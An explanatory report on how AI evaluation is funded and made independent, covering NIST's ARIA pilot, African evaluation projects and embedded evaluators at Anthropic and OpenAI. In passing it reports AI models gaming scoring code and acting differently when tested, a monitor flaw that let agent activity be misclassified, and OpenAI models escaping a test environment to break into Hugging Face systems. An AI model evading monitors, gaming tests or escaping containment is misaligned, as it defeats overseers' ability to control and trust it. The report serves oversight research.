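# Public research centres and training programmes for AI evaluation

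## AI evaluation and what it takes to do it

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system to learn what it can do, how it fails and what effects it has in use. Most systems now tested are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and the products that companies build on them. Testers can check ordinary software against a specification, written in advance, of what each part should do, but nobody writes one for a language model. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that researchers cannot easily predict which tasks a new model will manage. They therefore have to try it and see.

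Governments pay for some AI evaluation work by running their own testing bodies, funding laboratories and university centres to develop methods, and paying students to learn those methods, sometimes in return for years of public service. Following one evaluation from start to finish is the easiest way to see what this money has to cover.

### From a question to a conclusion

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, published the results of a small pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) in November 2025. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that NIST tested seven applications, submitted by five organisations, in three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoiling it, planning a meal and planning a trip. NIST chose these harmless subjects to stand in for real risks. A spoiler stands for private or dangerous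 information, and a meal that ignores the user's diet stands for the harms that can come from AI tailoring its answers to a person.

The meal planner evaluation tests whether a chatbot gives food advice that fits its user's stated restrictions. To make this scorable, NIST wrote a rule, which it calls a guardrail, that the application must withhold recipes that break the restrictions but must not withhold food information the user is entitled to. A chatbot that refuses every request therefore also fails. Evaluators call what they want to measure the construct. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says they should define the construct, and state what it leaves out, before they run anything. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Kenya and the European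 Union. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also asks evaluators to commit publicly to their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules, which makes it harder to change the pass mark after seeing the scores.

Evaluators then need tasks. NIST (2025) wrote eight prompts for the meal planner, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The user wants a vegetarian version, then a version for under $50, then one that allows for nut allergies, then one for a coeliac patient. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a good task as one on which two experts working separately would reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. The coeliac prompt does well by that standard, since a recipe with an ordinary wheat bun is plainly wrong. In another, the user asks for the food "the more raw, the better", and experts might well disagree about whether a good answer complies, warns or refuses. If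 evaluators borrow an existing set of tasks instead, it may be so easy that every strong model scores near the top, or the answers may have been in the model's training data.

When an evaluator runs the model, the wording of the prompt, the time the model may spend reasoning and the number of attempts it gets can all change the result. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator first searches for the settings that produce its best performance, a process called elicitation. The International Network advises doing that search on different items from those that produce the reported score. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items for exploring, 70 to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30%, which nobody looks at until the end, for the final result. Without this separation, the score partly reflects how well the evaluator fitted the settings to the questions. The evaluator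 also repeats each item several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Every input and output is logged, along with the exact version of the model.

A recipe is much harder to score than a multiple-choice answer. Across the whole ARIA pilot, seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. When NIST asked them whether an application had violated its guardrail, their first, uncalibrated answers were "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. Human labelling is slow, so large evaluations often use a second language model to grade the answers against a written marking scheme. Evaluators then need to compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

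NIST combined the annotators' labels into a score with a maximum of 10, where higher means riskier. One meal-planning application scored 6.30 on the eight fixed prompts. Someone should read the transcripts before anyone relies on such a score, because models sometimes look up the answers online or exploit a flaw in the scoring code, and they may behave differently when the prompt reveals that it is a test. Even if the transcripts show none of these problems, the score applies only to this version of the application, with these prompts and settings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should be re-examined before it is applied to an updated model or a new setting. How much a score proves (its validity) and how precise it is (its measurement uncertainty) are problems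 for measurement science.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and field tests

The eight hamburger prompts amount to a very small benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and give every system the same test. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, they suit evaluators who are short of time, expertise or money, but cannot meet every objective. A benchmark covers only what its designers thought to include.

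In red teaming, people try to make the system fail. NIST told its red teamers to get the meal planner to recommend food containing a forbidden ingredient, and to get the trip planner to state falsehoods with confidence, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST then asked them how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would run into it.

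In a field test, researchers observe people using the system for an ordinary purpose. Field testers in NIST's ARIA programme planned a meal around their own preferences and stopped when they had what they needed. They then answered a set of questions, including how likely they were to cook the dish. NIST expects that such tests, with enough participants, will show what content users actually encounter and whom it helps or harms.

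The three kinds of test can produce quite different results for the same product. NIST published example scores for three applications, each in a different scenario, so the columns below are not comparable.

| Kind of test | Who supplies the prompts | Trip planner | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | The evaluator, in advance | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | People trying to break the guardrail | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
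| Field test | People with an ordinary purpose | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score | | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner looked riskiest on the fixed prompts and safest in the field, while the order was reversed for the television application. In all three columns the overall score equals the worst of the three results; a plain average would have put the meal planner at about 4.2 instead of 6.3. This was a pilot with few applications, so the individual figures deserve little weight. But an organisation that had run only one kind of test, or combined the same results by another formula, would have reached a different opinion of the product.

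The choice also depends on who needs the answer. Most current methods come from developers, who want to compare and improve models. They offer limited help to an organisation deciding whether to adopt a model, such as a hospital, as *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues. Two other kinds of test matter for public programmes. Agent evaluations test systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without an AI's help.

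### The five parts of evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is the combination of people, methods, computing power, model access and mandate that an evaluator needs. A mandate is a recognised task or authority to evaluate that comes from a law, a commission or an agreement and gives somebody a reason to act on the result.

Suppose a university group wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network without human help. If the group has no security specialists, it lacks *people* who can build a realistic network and tell a real break-in from a transcript that merely describes one. If it has the specialists but only an old benchmark on which every recent model scores 95%, it lacks *methods*, and it will learn nothing from running the test. Better tests can be expensive to make. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't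 keep up*, 2026) that a harder version of one popular security benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Even with a good test, the group still needs *computing power*, *model access* and a *mandate*. Each attempt at a task may take the model many hours, and the group needs many attempts at each task, so without a budget for computing power it will finish only a fraction of them. Without model access, it cannot start until the model is on public sale. Limited access can be nearly as bad. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with other testers, quickly hit its usage cap, and sometimes have days where they used to have weeks. If the group has everything except a mandate, it can test before release only when the company invites it, and no one has to read its report.

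Institutes do not acquire these parts all at once. Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents in 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document records Kenya running a model. Kenya may have been able to run one, but the case shows that an institute can have a mandate and capable staff and still contribute to a test that others run.

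Money is not on the list because it is a means of getting the other items. It can pay for staff, research on methods and rented computing power. Access and a mandate are harder to buy because they depend on a developer's consent or on a legislature.

### Who evaluates, and why developers know the most

Developers test their own models during training and before release, and also bring in third-party evaluators, who neither develop nor use the system under test. OpenAI describes three forms of this outside work: independent evaluations in areas such as biological and cyber risk, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try the model on real tasks from their field. Third-party evaluators include companies, such as Apollo Research and the consulting firm Accenture, and non-profits, such as METR. Universities build many of the benchmarks and study whether they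 work. Government bodies also test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The best known of these bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that, until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model by sending it prompts through an external interface shortly before its release. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

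Outside evaluators want access to AI companies because developers hold the records of a model's training data, design choices, early test results and internal use, and many of these records exist nowhere else. Companies have reasons to guard this information. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators who are given access may still be unable to publish all they learn. When METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, it could state its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator's independence depends directly on who controls its access and who pays for its work.

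Staff are concentrated in much the same place. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' employees and contractors. This is probably partly because tests for dangerous abilities in frontier models developed close to the companies that build those models and far from the older traditions of government measurement. *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) had already described this split. People who want to work on the newest models also have an obvious reason to work for the companies that build them.

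However, what happens when a bank or a school uses a model is visible mainly to that bank or school, not to the developer. Kalkar and colleagues point out that often nobody collects this information.

### The public arrangements

Governments build evaluation capacity through several kinds of institution. A measurement laboratory works out how to measure something and how far to trust the result. NIST is the main American example, and it dates its work in this area to tests of automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. A government testing institute, such as CAISI or AISI, examines models itself, usually by agreement with their developers.

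A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is an American research organisation that an outside operator runs under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency, giving the agency access to specialists who are not civil servants. A university research centre uses public money to develop methods and train researchers; in a cooperative research centre, the agency and the university do the research jointly. Carnegie Mellon University and NIST have a cooperative centre for AI measurement. Carnegie Mellon's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)* describes the centre's approach, which begins with defining a system's purpose and ends with trials among its users. A scholarship for service pays for a student's degree in return for a set period of government work, and graduates who don't complete that work must repay the money.

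An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a public authority, or another organisation with that role, has licensed or designated to check whether an AI system or its developer meets set requirements. An IVO could be a large firm or a single consultant. Its task is narrower than evaluation in general because somebody else has written the requirements. California enacted a framework for designating IVOs in September 2026, but it does not require any developer to hire one.

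## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent when nobody with a stake in the result can control what it tests or reports. That control can take several forms, and an evaluator may be free of only some of them. For example, a university laboratory may take no money from AI companies but still need a company's permission to test a model before release.

### Six kinds of independence

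| Kind of independence | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Financial | Who pays the evaluator, and could a bad result end the payments? |
| Operational | Who chooses the questions, the methods and the timing? |
| Of access | Who can withdraw the model, the data or the computing power? |
| Of publication | Who can delay, cut or block the report? |
| Political | Can a minister or official steer the work or punish an unwelcome finding? |
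| Intellectual | Does the evaluator share the developer's assumptions about which risks matter? |

The most precise rules concern money. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators' pay should not depend on what they find. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still have no say over what the public learns.

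A test of Google's Gemini model came close to this kind of independence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, ran the test in a sealed computing environment. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report, and no safety score for Gemini was published.

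The auditing organisation Eticas has had one audit published and another left unpublished. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned it to audit Robot Laura, a system that predicts which Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate, and that audit was published in 2021. Eticas also audited a Latin American country's child-welfare system, which scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables. It delivered the report in March 2020, but the report has never been published. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), whose two authors work for Eticas, says the model worked in practice as a detector of poverty. Six years after the audit, the paper could describe the findings only if it left the country unnamed.

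Freedom to publish is of little use to an evaluator without access to the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also describe how Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records. The authorities refused access, so Amnesty published its method and its human rights findings instead of an audit.

Public money does not guarantee access. The US government funds CAISI, but Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* argues that the centre's reliance on voluntary agreements leaves it open to industry influence. CAISI also answers to the government of the day, which makes it politically dependent.

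### The PAAI framework

Adan and colleagues, who documented Kenya's part in international joint testing, built a framework for tracing who holds these kinds of control. They call it PAAI, after its four headings: power, access, adequacy and independence.

One definition of independence requires that evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results, and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. This is stricter than the everyday meaning, since an honest and outspoken evaluator whose computing budget is about to run out would not fully qualify.

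An evaluator's power consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what the evaluation tests and how. An institute with full design authority decides what counts as harm, which measures to use and how to score the answers, while one with less may write tasks or translations for a framework that others have set. Infrastructure authority is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models.

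Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources, including how long they last. Adequacy covers whether the tests are rigorous enough and whether they suit the place where people will use the system. Independence has four levels:

- none, where the evaluator has no documented control over what it tests, runs or publishes;
- minimal, where it contributes content but cannot run or continue the evaluation;
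- partial, where it controls design and publication but somebody else can withdraw the infrastructure;
- high, where it controls design, running and publication, and only a shortage of resources limits it.

To apply the framework, the team searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers separately coded every project, using public documents and a shared codebook, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They give no statistic for how often they disagreed, so it is hard to tell how much the categories depend on judgement.

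### Twelve African projects

| Who led the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | 4 | None in one and minimal in another; not assessed in two where no African author had a design or analysis role |
| Africans | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| Africans | Nobody (no models run) | 2 | Covers only a critique and a literature review |
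| Africans | Partly Africans | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |

Control over design alone never raised a project above "partial". A shortage of equipment does not fully explain the pattern. Researchers in Barcelona trained a model to read fetal ultrasound scans on a single ordinary graphics card, then tested it on scans from hospitals in five African countries. The study credits ten co-authors from African institutions with collecting images, but records no African role in the design or analysis.

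The two projects that scored "high" are unusual. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of processor time, which a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for. A team at South African universities measured the sentiment of more than 115,000 tweets with university computers, paid cloud services and volunteer annotators. Both teams worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves, so no company could deny them access. But neither team was evaluating a company's product, which is when people usually most want an independent evaluator.

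Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly assume the link between infrastructure and independence, because they count the ability to run tests as part of being independent. They also treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because no provider can withdraw it at will during the funded period. This is reasonable as a measure of access, but it leaves out any influence a donor has over what the evaluator proposes next, which matters for university centres that depend on donations.

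### Three international joint tests

These results might simply reflect a lack of money in Africa. To check, the researchers also coded three joint tests from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025 by the international network of government AI institutes, most of which belong to rich countries. They made one record for each institute in each test, 29 in all.

In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models. Neither Canada nor Kenya has a documented role in running a model, so national income cannot be the only explanation for who ran them. Kenya's part in the design grew. In the February exercise its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and by July they were writing ten new tasks. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the annotation guides.

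In the July exercise, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model. In most risk categories, they did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues observe that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the graders, though they do not claim that this caused the errors. The February exercise fits their observation less well, because the automated grader disagreed with humans most often on Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan co-led the multilingual testing and ran its own tests.

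Documents can show who did what, according to the people who wrote them, but not why. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis, or the leading institutes may have left them no other role. Reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so some roles may have gone unreported. The contracts that set the real terms of access are private. Two of the twelve African projects are Kenya's contributions to these same joint tests, so the second set of records extends the first but does not independently confirm it. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out how the institutes negotiated their roles.

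### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to an employee's. Such evaluators gain a great deal of access, but they depend on the company they are assessing for all of it.

In an early trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. GovAI reports that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator sending prompts from outside would almost certainly have missed it.

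However, working on site does not guarantee access. That summer, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Unlike bank examiners and nuclear inspectors, who also work on site, METR and Redwood had no legal authority and were there with OpenAI's permission.

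OpenAI's November agreements were narrower than its promise, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. METR can choose its own priorities, but the first phase covers only one training run, OpenAI's largest to use reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice.

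The hardest negotiations seem to have been about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Mowshowitz quotes the terms Apollo accepted, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

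On the PAAI scale, this arrangement would rate "partial" at best. Apollo has real control over its methods, but OpenAI supplies everything Apollo works on and can hold back some of the evidence. The right to disclose a refusal is valuable because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. GovAI recommends going further, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a statement of whether any redaction affects the conclusions. It also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. A developer could use such a clause to suppress any result it disliked, so an evaluator that accepted one would have very little independence in publishing.

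When an evaluator reports a conclusion without the evidence, readers have to take it on trust. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean the term as a criticism. The evaluator's other interests then matter more, because nobody outside can repeat the work. Buck says that Redwood, where he works, could survive losing its official relationships with AI companies. An evaluator that depends on one large client might not survive such a loss.

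The prospect of a future job at the company raises a similar problem. GovAI suggests a waiting period before an evaluator can join one of the company's competitors, which would protect the company's secrets. To protect the evaluation, the waiting period would have to cover jobs at the company itself. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

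The label "embedded" covers different relationships. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the inner workings of models. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Academics who depend on credits

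Academics who test models from outside can run their own studies, but they depend on the companies for access. Masakhane, an African research community, produced Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages. Its researchers chose the design and published independently, but they tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI. Several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team could see only each model's inputs and outputs, and the companies could end its access.

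Adan and colleagues collected the published terms of the programmes that the African projects used. None of the programmes offers long-term access that renews automatically. OpenAI does not disclose how long its research credits last, and researchers must reapply for more, which it grants at its discretion. IrokoBench, another African-language benchmark, had to combine five short-term sources of support. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

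The most obvious effect is that a team whose credits have run out cannot test the next model, even if its benchmark is still good. A less visible effect may be caution, because researchers who expect to reapply have a reason to avoid findings that would annoy the provider. The study's documents show who could withdraw the credits, but not that any team softened a finding to keep them.

Paying the full commercial price removes the need to reapply, but a company can still restrict the account, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*. Access is more secure when evaluators test models whose weights anyone can download. Singapore's institute used two such models in the February 2025 joint test. With the weights and its own computers, an evaluator can repeat a test for years, whatever the developer thinks of the results. This does not help evaluators who need to study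 closed models.

The Uhura team rated "partial" on the PAAI scale, which is also the highest rating Apollo could expect at OpenAI. Their positions are still very different. The Uhura team can publish freely about a model it sees only from outside, while Apollo will see far more but may have to leave some of it out of what it publishes.

### Shared networks and shared views

An evaluator with secure funding, access and publication rights may still overlook whatever the developer overlooks. Kalkar and colleagues quote Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who see "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. On this view, there is a danger of an ideological "monoculture" because the two groups often share professional and social networks and have similar ideas about the nature of AI's risks.

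The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* is a harsher criticism from inside the same community. It describes AI safety as a social cluster that includes Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AISI, and argues that their work has ended up helping AI companies. In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting regulations passed.

The evidence for overlap is mostly testimony from people who know the field. It is believable, given how few evaluators there are, but it does not show how much the overlap changes results. Kalkar and colleagues rely partly on a comparison with forensic science, where expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias. They leave how to detect ideological conflicts to further research. METR found the monitoring flaw at Anthropic, which suggests that people in the same network can still find faults in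 each other's work.

A shared outlook probably has more effect on which questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current American proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect more common harms. A team looking for models that deceive their developers would have had no reason to examine the child-welfare system that Eticas audited.

The main reply is that expertise is scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance because a model only pretends to have accepted its training. People usually learn this by working on frontier models or with people who do, and an evaluator without that background would be easier to fool.

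This is a good reason to use insiders for some tests but a weaker reason to use them for all, since checking whether a product works for disabled people, for example, requires accessibility specialists and disabled testers. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes that companies admit several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. OpenAI admitted four organisations, but all work on the alignment, monitoring or inner workings of models, so their disagreements may be fairly narrow.

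Many of the people writing about independence have a stake in it. Brundage (2026), who argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts, works for AVERI. Kalkar and colleagues belong to evaluation organisations, including Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights, and the broader field they recommend would create more work for such groups. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require the kind of audit that Eticas sells. Their first-hand accounts of access terms and unpublished reports would be hard to get from anyone else, but their views on how much evaluation society should pay for deserve more caution.

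## The case for paying for evaluation with public money

Governments could leave evaluation to the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that buy them. The usual argument that they should help to pay for it has four premises:

1. Good test methods benefit many people who did not pay for them.
2. Private buyers therefore pay for too few of them.
3. Developers who pay their own evaluators give those evaluators a conflict of interest.
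4. Public funding can correct both problems.

Even if all four are true, public funding may not be the best remedy, since a levy on developers might work as well. The argument for public funding is also much stronger for research on how to test than for the testing of a particular product.

### A toy example

Suppose hospitals use a benchmark to choose AI systems that summarise patients' notes, but nobody knows whether a high score means fewer mistakes on the ward. A validation study would cost $2 million and save each of 20 hospital groups $300,000 by helping them avoid bad purchases (these figures are invented). The study would be worth $6 million in total, three times its cost, but any group that paid for it alone would lose $1.7 million.

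The 20 groups could share the cost at $100,000 each, and each would end up $200,000 better off. But a group that contributes nothing and reads the published results ends up $300,000 better off, so each has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. Seven contributors would be enough to cover the cost, so each group can more easily hope that seven others will volunteer.

The conclusion depends on the numbers. If the study were worth only $80,000 to each group, its total value would be $1.6 million and nobody, including the government, should fund it. If one developer expected the study to bring in $3 million of sales, that developer would pay for the whole study. A research firm could also break even by selling the results to 14 buyers for $150,000 each, provided that the buyers didn't share them. An official deciding whether to fund the study does not know its true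 value, and hospitals that won't be paying for it have an incentive to exaggerate that value.

### Are benchmarks public goods?

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its producer cannot easily stop anyone from using. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) makes the most detailed case for treating AI benchmarks as public goods.

In the model, a producer decides how much to invest (*I*) in a benchmark's validity (*B*). Society gains *V(B)* − *C(I)*, the benchmark's value minus its cost. The producer gains only α*V(B)* − *C(I)*, where α is the share of the value it can keep. Society gains most if spending continues until the last dollar adds just a dollar of total benefit. The producer counts only its own benefit, so it spends less than this whenever α is less than 1. In the toy example, α for a single hospital group is $300,000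 ÷ $6 million, or 0.05.

In the model, producers underinvest if they cannot keep the full value of their work. The model does not estimate how large the shortfall is, and Esposito and Zhang list the real value of α as a question for future research.

Esposito and Zhang also explain why the problem should get worse. They write a model's score as *s* = *q* + ξ + ε/*B*, where *q* is its true quality, ξ is systematic bias (for example, from leaked questions) and ε is random noise, which has a larger effect as the benchmark's validity, *B*, falls. A question separates the best models most clearly when its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do, so each improvement in the models makes some questions useless. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, lasted about 18 months before models passed the human score. Replacement questions have to be harder, and the two assume that the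 cost of these questions rises more and more steeply because few experts can write them. A benchmark therefore needs a continuing budget. The steep rise in cost would matter less if AI systems could do much of the writing.

Validation studies fit the definition of a public good better than benchmarks do. When everybody uses the same questions, the questions leak into training data, so each group's use makes the benchmark less useful to others. Esposito and Zhang would keep live questions secret while publishing how the benchmark's owner writes them, chooses experts and checks for leaks. But a private firm that keeps its questions secret can also recover its costs by charging for the test, as companies that run language exams do. If a validation study finds that a benchmark does not predict mistakes on the ward, every hospital can use the published finding without making it less useful to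 others.

Secret questions do not guarantee a useful benchmark either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. Hiding the questions and their weighting narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation is meant to generate hypotheses, and its designers chose benchmarks that gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers did. Still, it suggests that a public funder should check what a benchmark rewards before paying to keep its questions secret.

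### What the pay data show

Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, to show that good questions are expensive. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, this work paid them about 15 to 25% more per hour than their main jobs. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarce credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while people doing routine tasks earned almost no premium. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter.

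This is reasonable evidence that the platform's clients pay more for difficult expert work, but of little else. The measure of difficulty combined a rating, the time taken and the variation in quality scores. It did not record whether a task had produced a question that could distinguish between the best models. Freelance work may also pay more per hour because it is insecure, in which case part of the premium is not due to scarcity.

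High pay shows that somebody is buying expert judgement. It would look the same if the market were supplying as much as society needs, so it is not evidence of underinvestment. Esposito and Zhang accept that the pay data do not establish the full social value of hard questions.

The pay data that Esposito and Zhang use also come from micro1, a company with an interest in the conclusion. It sells the kind of labour that they call scarce, and Esposito is its chief economist. They build on a theory from *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), and Ansari is micro1's founder and chief executive. The full wage study is still unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet check the sample or the adjustments.

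### When the seller pays for the rating

Credit ratings are the best-known warning about sellers who pay for their own assessments. A rating agency grades bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, by how likely the borrower is to repay. John Moody began publishing ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals. In the early 1970s the large agencies began charging the issuer, the company or government that sells the bond.

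In *Statement of Lawrence J. White*, evidence to a US Senate committee, White (2009) lists several possible reasons for the switch and says that nobody has settled the question. One is the photocopier, which let investors copy a friend's manual instead of buying their own. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) uses an economic model to show that investor-paid ratings are efficient if agencies can prevent free-riding, but that investors get too little information if they can't. If the photocopier was the cause, the problem of the 20 hospital groups led directly to the conflict of interest, because when users can avoid paying, only the seller is left to pay.

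The new model caused no serious problems for about three decades. White credits the agencies' concern for their reputations and the number of issuers, which ran to thousands, so losing any one of them did an agency little harm. Mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors out of bundles of home loans, removed this protection. A handful of investment banks issued them in huge volumes, so a bank that disliked one rating could threaten to take all its business elsewhere. The securities were also hard for outsiders to understand, and the agencies influenced their design by deciding which mixtures of loans would earn which grades. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' yearly revenues rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products.

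The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the 2008 crash, called the credit rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It blamed pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, but also flawed computer models, the pursuit of market share, a lack of resources and weak public oversight.

The ratings could have been wrong even if the agencies were honest. White describes a model by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp in which some agencies rate a product too generously and others too harshly by mistake, and the issuer buys the most generous rating, so the ratings that investors see are too high on average. The bias is larger for complicated products because the agencies' estimates differ more.

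Frontier AI looks more like mortgage-backed securities than ordinary company bonds, because there are few developers and outsiders cannot easily inspect their products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its future models. However, several leading evaluators are non-profits, which have less reason than Moody's did to chase market share.

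White puts much of the blame on government. From 1936, American regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the recognised agencies rated as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created an official category of rating agency, which had only three members at the end of 2000. Banks had to use these agencies' ratings whether or not they trusted them. New laws that recognise or require AI evaluators could have the same effect if they approve only a few organisations.

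A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence than a financial crisis, which has too many causes for anyone to isolate the effect of who paid for evaluation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on 473 industrial plants that were subject to pollution audits. Plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some of their readings. In the second year, these auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

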